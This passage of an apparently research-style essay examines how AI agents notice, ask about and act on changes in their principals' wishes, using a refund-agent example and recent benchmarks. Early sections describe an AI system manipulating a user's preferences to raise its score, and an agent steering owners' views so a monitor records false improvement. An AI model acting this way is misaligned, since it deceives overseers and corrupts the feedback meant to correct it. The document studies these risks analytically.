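The same owners can therefore consider a refund worth paying in May but not in June. If no way of acting is best as judged from every state of mind the person could reach, the problem is "normatively ambiguous". Better monitoring can't resolve this, because even if the agent knows θ and how it changes, as Carroll and colleagues assume, somebody still has to decide which state of mind to judge its actions by.

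The shop could run into Alice's problem too. In a calm month, the owners might tell the agent to keep paying goodwill refunds even if they are tempted to stop during a bad quarter. If the bad quarter comes and they tell the agent to stop, it has two conflicting instructions from the same people, who gave the earlier one for this situation.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing among a person's states of mind, and find a serious weakness in each. An agent that serves a person's initial wishes may hold them to those wishes after a genuine change of mind, while one that serves their final wishes has a reason to influence those wishes. The most cautious rule, ParetoUD, accepts a way of acting only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would consider it at least as good as the agent doing nothing. In some of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only option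 this rule accepts. The examples are small and invented, so they can prove that a rule can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it would.

### When the agent changes the principal's mind

Because the agent's action appears in the formula for θ′, the agent can cause the change that a monitor is supposed to detect. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. The first showing scores −100 by Bob's original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. Over three or more steps, a system that maximises Bob's total score, with each step judged by his standards at the time, will convert him. Making the system more short-sighted removes some of these incentives but leaves others, such as the incentive to show clickbait, which is rewarded within a single step.

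Suppose the supplier trains the refund agent to keep owners from overruling its decisions often. The agent might learn to put customers' grateful messages at the top of its weekly report. Owners who had been about to end goodwill refunds might then come to like the refunds. They would overrule the agent less often, and a monitor that used their verdicts as labels would record an improvement. The figures would look the same if the agent had become better at its job.

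By Carroll and colleagues' definition, an agent influences a person if the person's states of mind develop differently than they would have if the agent had done nothing. The shop can't make this comparison, because its two owners read the reports and no one can observe how their states of mind would have developed if they hadn't.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations, and that any system people use will shape what they want. They would limit this influence instead of trying to avoid it. One constraint limits how much conflict a system may create between a person's short-term wants and longer-term commitments. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end, would not prefer some readily available alternative. This second constraint has the same weakness as serving final wishes, because the agent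 may have shaped the person who looks back. It therefore needs the separate limits on manipulation that they also call for. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch without experiments, and it depends on estimating wishes that nobody can observe directly.

There is little evidence on how much agents influence people in practice. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) says that current agents' ability to reshape preferences is poorly understood. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, concludes that an AI has distorted a user's values only if the user connects the shift in their values, or their regret, with something the AI said or did. Otherwise, the case is marked "unknown" or "no". This guards against blaming the AI for ordinary changes of mind, but it leaves out people who never noticed the influence.

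### What reasons and corrections reveal

The best reply to the no-trace argument is that its premise seldom holds for long. People usually change their minds for a reason, and that reason tends to leave evidence. If the owners decided against goodwill refunds because cash was short, their bank balance would have fallen first. Once the agent acts against their new wishes, they can also object, which gives the monitor new data.

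A sign that a principal has reason to change its wishes is weaker evidence of a change than it seems. A low bank balance makes one owner stricter about refunds and another more generous, for fear of losing customers. If these owners tighten refunds in half of all cash shortages, an alarm triggered by a low balance will be right half the time. That is enough reason to ask the owners, but hardly enough to stop paying refunds.

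Corrections are better evidence that a user's wishes have changed. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) considers a user whose preferences switch at most K times over T tasks, and an agent that is certain what the user wants. Without feedback after it acts, the agent has the same information whether or not a switch has happened, so its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to T. If the user corrects the first mistake after each switch and the agent updates its memory, it makes at most about K mistakes. For example, an agent that keeps bringing Coke to someone who now prefers Sprite needs only one correction. In a simulation in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026), an agent that kept exploring alternatives also recovered after users' preferences changed, while agents that relied on past frequencies did much worse.

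The proof assumes that the correction reveals what the right action would have been. An agent can learn less from a bare objection, because people are inconsistent even when their views are stable. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs within and between sessions. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same pair 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some may have reconsidered and others may just have been tired, but their choices alone didn't show which.

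Suppose the owners used to reject 10% of the goodwill refunds they looked at, on a whim, and now reject 90%. One rejection then has a likelihood ratio of 9, and by the approximate formula a CUSUM detector needs about seven verdicts to detect the change at an ARL of 160,000. If an owner explains with a verdict that the shop no longer accepts late returns, that one verdict is enough to reveal the change.

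There is some direct evidence that corrections contain information a model can't work out for itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise answers that users had criticised in real conversations. The larger model resolved 89% of the issues with the user's feedback and 70% without it, while the smaller model resolved 53% and 26%. They then asked a third, stronger model to choose the better revision in cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the problem. It chose correctly in only 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. A shop that replaced its owners' verdicts with a model's would risk the same errors.

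Two details weaken this evidence. On the real conversations, human annotators agreed only slightly with the model that judged whether an issue had been resolved. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also filtered out feedback that reflected personal taste, such as a user's remark that a recipe should be vegan. A change in one principal's wishes would often appear in such feedback.

Corrections are also hard to interpret. *UPSHIFT* (2026) assumes that a user who steps in is, on average, trying to get a more satisfying response, but allows that a follow-up message may just move the task along. *Feedback by Design* (2026) examines how and why feedback to conversational agents breaks down.

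The larger obstacle is that principals delegate work to avoid looking at it. If the owners review one refund in fifty, and 8% of refunds are for late returns, they will have judged seven late returns only after about 4,400 refunds, or 44 days. By then the agent has paid about 350 refunds that the owners didn't want, at a cost of up to $35,000. If only the staff review refunds, the owners never give those verdicts. The staff could get them in a morning by showing the owners seven late returns, but they would first need a reason to pick late returns.

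## Whether agents notice or ask when a principal's wishes change

The shop's staff might think of late returns if they overheard an owner complaining about them, and an agent that reads the owners' email might find the same complaint. Some researchers think the agent should then check with its principal. In their view, only the owners can decide whether they still want to pay these refunds, so the agent has to interpret the signs correctly or ask. In 2026, several groups tested whether agents notice such signs. They used simulated users because real conversations seldom record when or why people change their minds.

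### Tests of whether agents notice

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users and tested 25 models on 4,245 questions. One user likes to discuss philosophy by the Socratic method. She becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but she mentions only the new job. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model has to choose among five replies, one of which suits her old preference.

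The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which was possible because the test kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the history. When models answered wrongly, they chose the old preference 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected by chance. But they also did badly on preferences that had not changed, and the average gap between the two kinds of question was only 2.7 percentage points, so most of the difficulty was in using a long history at all.

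Li and colleagues isolated the change better in a smaller experiment with 200 questions about changed preferences. GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%, and neither did better when given only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. People could usually work out the change without being told. Three annotators saw the old preference and what the user had said about the life event, and at least two of them picked the intended new preference for 52 of 60 questions.

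*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions a broken leg months later. The model then gets three separate requests: to say whether the user still cycles to work, to write a bike maintenance plan on the assumption that they do, and to plan the week's commute. When the test appeared in May 2026, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. Newer models may do better, though GPT-6 Astra's score on HorizonBench suggests that not all would.

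*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated robots that have to learn a site's unwritten rules about which action is acceptable. After each completed action, the robot learns only whether that action was acceptable. In some sequences of 40 jobs, the rule changed without notice at job 20. The refund agent would be in a similar position if the owners began to reject late returns without explaining why.

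### Where agents fail

An agent can miss the evidence that a principal's wishes have changed, find it but not act on it, or keep following a preference that has lapsed, and these failures need different remedies.

An agent that searches its records for text resembling the current question often misses relevant evidence. In HorizonBench, a keyword search returned the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have included it for 22.1%. A conversation about a new job shares few words with a question about respect. The shop's agent could likewise search for "late returns" and miss an email about running out of cash.

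Models also fail to apply changes they recognise. When both remarks in a STALE scenario concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the change 92% of the time when asked directly, but took it into account in only 71% of the requests that depended on it. When the consequence was indirect, as with the broken leg, the figures were 69% and 55%. A refund agent with this fault could correctly report that the owners dislike late returns and still refund the next one.

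Models are least likely to drop an outdated preference when someone repeats it. If the request assumed the old fact was still true, Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected it only 30% of the time when the remarks concerned that same fact, and 14% when the link was indirect. An employee who writes "since we refund late returns, please process these" could therefore lead an agent to keep applying the old policy. Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, a memory system that stores notes for a model. When new evidence contradicted an old note, LightMem often retrieved the note, but it flagged only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update.

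CRAFT's main method had a similar weakness. It gives priority to what happened in nearly identical situations, so after a rule change it kept relying on approvals from before the change. Each acceptable action earned one point and each wrong one lost a point. After the change, the method averaged 0.298 points per job, compared with 0.317 for a plain memory of past corrections. Zhang and colleagues then had the robot delete old approvals that a new rejection contradicted. In that test the score rose from 0.351 to 0.378, but a robot given the rule would have scored 0.883.

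In a small robot simulation, a language-model agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol with editable notes chose a wrong action in 4 of 30 jobs after a rule change, while CRAFT's method did so in 9. Some of the old and new rules allowed the same action, so the lower error count doesn't show that the agent had worked out the new rule.

An old approval in an agent's memory can work like a permission that nobody has reviewed. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and found more research on storing and retrieving it than on revoking it. One remedy, used in *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), is to label each stored preference as active, superseded or retracted, and to record the evidence for it and where it applies. HabitusMem did best among the memory systems compared in that paper on VitaBench 2.0 (Chen, Zhang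 and colleagues, 2026), a test in which the preferences of 56 simulated users appear, lapse or shift between tasks.

Chao and colleagues' own prototype, which rechecks old notes whenever new evidence arrives, raised a small model's score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognising changes and rejecting outdated assumptions. The model still scored only 32% to 43% on requests that required it to apply a change unprompted.

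### Asking as sampling

Even an agent that noticed every sign that its principal's wishes might have changed would often have to ask whether they had. To make HorizonBench realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named an event they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, once before the event and again two weeks after it. After 17.5% of the events, at least two of the six ratings had moved by three or more points on a seven-point scale. An agent that assumed a change of mind after every such event would be wrong more than four times in five, but one that asked after each event would find a change about once in six.

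Many changes come without an event that the agent could observe, so it may have to put some ordinary decisions to the principal. Asking is then a form of auditing in which the principal supplies the label. If the agent asks about a fraction p of its decisions,

delay in decisions = answers needed ÷ p.

Detecting a rise in wrong refunds from 5% to 25% takes 41 answers. An agent that asks about 1% of its decisions, which is one question a day at the shop, makes 4,100 decisions before the alarm. Asking about 10%, or ten questions a day, reduces that to 410.

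The owners' decision to stop paying late returns takes more answers to detect, because it affects only 8% of refunds. How many more depends on how the shop uses the answers:

| How the shop uses the owners' answers | Refunds paid before the alarm, asking about 1% | Asking about 10% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counts all rejections together | 25,000 | 2,500 |
| Counts late returns separately, with a strict threshold | 8,750 | 875 |
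| Counts late returns separately, with a low threshold | 2,900 | 290 |
| Asks the owners for their reason | 1,250 | 125 |

As calculated earlier, detecting the change by counting all rejections together takes about 250 answers. Counting late returns separately, with the strict threshold, takes about seven verdicts on them if their rejection rate rises from 10% to 90%. One verdict is enough if the owner explains it.

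The low threshold works because verdicts arrive slowly. Suppose a CUSUM detector adds one for each rejected late return, subtracts one for each approved one, and raises the alarm at two. If the owners' wishes haven't changed, it gives a false alarm about once in 110 verdicts. At one question a day, the owners judge a late return only every 12 or 13 days, so a false alarm comes about once in four years. At ten questions a day, one comes every four or five months, which is still tolerable if the alarm only leads to another question. By the time of a real alarm, the shop has paid about 235 unwanted refunds at the 1% rate, or 23 at the 10% rate, at up to $100 each.

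### A changed mind or an inconsistent one

The calculation assumes that the owners are fairly consistent while their wishes stay the same. In *DRACULA*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) measured how much people's choices vary over time. They had 19 computer scientists use an agent that writes research reports. Before each report, the agent proposed actions, such as adding a section on datasets, and the user picked the ones they wanted. Five months later, 18 of them chose again for four of their earlier queries. Their new choices predicted the old ones with an F1 score of 0.672.

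F1 combines two shares. Precision is the share of the actions picked the second time that the user had also picked the first time. Recall is the share of the first picks that the user picked again. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Balepur and colleagues calculated the score once for the picked actions and once for the rejected ones, then averaged the two. Identical choices would score 1 and random ones about 0.5. If users picked about two-thirds of the actions each time, and switched equally often in each direction, a score of 0.672 means they reversed about 29% of their choices.

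A reversal rate that high would make the shop's detector far less useful. If the owners rejected 29% of late returns on a whim instead of 10%, the low threshold would give a false alarm about every 15 verdicts instead of every 110. A threshold of six would give one about every 850 verdicts instead of every 750,000. The shop could raise the threshold further. But if the owners also approved 29% of late returns on a whim after a real change, so that rejections rose from 29% to 71%, the detector would need about 32 verdicts instead of seven to detect the change at an average run length of 160,000. At one question a day, that takes more than a year.

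The 29% probably overstates the noise, because some users had reasons for changing their minds. One had picked an action that offered a new way to interpret a problem, then later rejected it because they now wanted solutions. Another no longer needed a definition of fall detection because they already knew what it was. The score also ranged from 0.434, no better than random choice, to 0.945 across users, so a detector tuned to the average user would raise too many false alarms for some principals and be needlessly slow for others.

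The shop could estimate the owners' inconsistency by asking them about the same late return twice in one week. Few people change their policy in a week, so most differences between the two answers would be noise, and a higher rate of differences over several months would suggest a real change. The explanations in DRACULA suggest that asking the owners why an answer has changed would be easier.

### When people stop reading the questions

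Asking more often speeds up detection only if the principal keeps paying attention. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The website Hyrax describes a more informative test, in which the testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. Their success rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic used its comparison of the two methods to justify making automatic approval the default, so it had an interest in the result.

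*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the permission prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 agent users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

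Suppose the shop asks the owners about 10% of refunds instead of 1%, and they respond by reading one question in ten and approving the rest. Rejections of late returns then rise only from 1% to 9% when the policy changes. A detector tuned to that rise needs about 99 verdicts on late returns, during which the shop pays about 12,400 refunds. With one question a day and full attention, the shop paid 8,750 refunds before the strict threshold triggered an alarm, so asking ten times as many questions would delay the alarm. Nobody has shown that attention falls this far at ten questions a day, but the shop could check by including among the questions a few refunds that the owners should obviously reject.

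*Options, Not Clicks* tests a way to prompt users less often. Users give permission for a stated scope, and the software reuses that permission for later actions within the scope. Reused permissions covered 41.9% of the agent's tool calls, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred this approach to ordinary prompts. It reduces fatigue, but a permission that stays in force can go out of date, so it should expire after a while.

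People also differ in how often they want an agent to ask. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated four users based on television characters, each over 99 sessions spanning four months. Every user had 14 preferences about the agent's manner, including when it should confirm an action and when it should act alone. About a third of these preferences differed between work and personal life. During the four months, five events each changed one preference. For instance, someone whose agent sends a message too early may want to confirm such messages from then on.

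The agents were poor at keeping track of changing preferences. With the best of four memory systems, they chose the right setting both before and after a change in 25.4% of cases, averaged over four language models. Without memory they did so in 11.2%, and when told the current preference, in 98.3%. The best memory system also tended to apply a preference from one part of the user's life to the other. A principal should therefore state directly how often the agent may ask, and the agent should check from time to time that this instruction still holds, since it can become outdated like the rest of the authorization.

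Some principals can't report a change because they haven't noticed it. The shop's owners might repeatedly refuse late returns and still say, if asked, that their policy hasn't changed. In DRACULA, users wrote five rules describing what they wanted from the agent. GPT-5 scored 0.603 when it used those rules to predict which actions they would pick, and 0.683 when it used their past choices. Asking the owners whether they would pay a particular refund is therefore probably a better way to detect an unnoticed change than asking whether their policy has changed.

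### When to ask

Asking the principal about randomly chosen decisions means nobody has to guess what might have changed. It also prevents the agent from steering the principal towards cases that make the agent look good. However, a random sample will seldom include rare kinds of decision.

A schedule can correct this. Suppose the shop sorts refunds into ten kinds and shows the owners one of each every Monday. With the low threshold, it would detect the new policy on late returns after about 13 days on average, compared with about 21 days if it asked the same number of questions at random. An expiry date forces one such review. The schedule works only if somebody has listed late returns as a separate kind. If the list had only "damaged" and "unwanted" goods, late returns would come up no more often than they would at random.

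The weekly review might also hold the owners' attention better than single questions. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users approve nearly every prompt but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. People may read a longer proposal more carefully because it arrives less often, though plans may also contain more to object to.

Asking before an irreversible act can prevent a loss as well as reveal a change in the principal's wishes. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that highly sensitive decisions should require the user to authenticate, since a yes-or-no prompt is too easy to click through. This suits a few large payments but works badly for goodwill refunds, because each is small, the money is hard to recover once paid, and asking before every one would return the work to the owners.

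Asking only when something looks wrong takes the least effort. Jenkins and colleagues recommend that an agent learn what its user wants and ask when it departs from the expected path, though they consider the right threshold an open question. A monitor's alarm could also prompt a question. If cash runs short or claims surge, one question at that moment may be more useful than months of questions asked at random times. But the agent would never ask about a change of mind that doesn't show up in the data.

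An agent's own uncertainty is an unreliable trigger for questions, for a similar reason. CRAFT's robots could ask up to three questions per sequence, and asked when they estimated a 25% to 75% chance that an action was acceptable. A robot that remembered an approval from before the rule change could be wrong but too confident to ask. When old situations recurred after a change, CRAFT's main method with questions did no better than the plain memory with questions. In a development study, having the robot ask after an error didn't help either. An agent therefore has to ask some questions even when neither it nor its monitor suspects a change.
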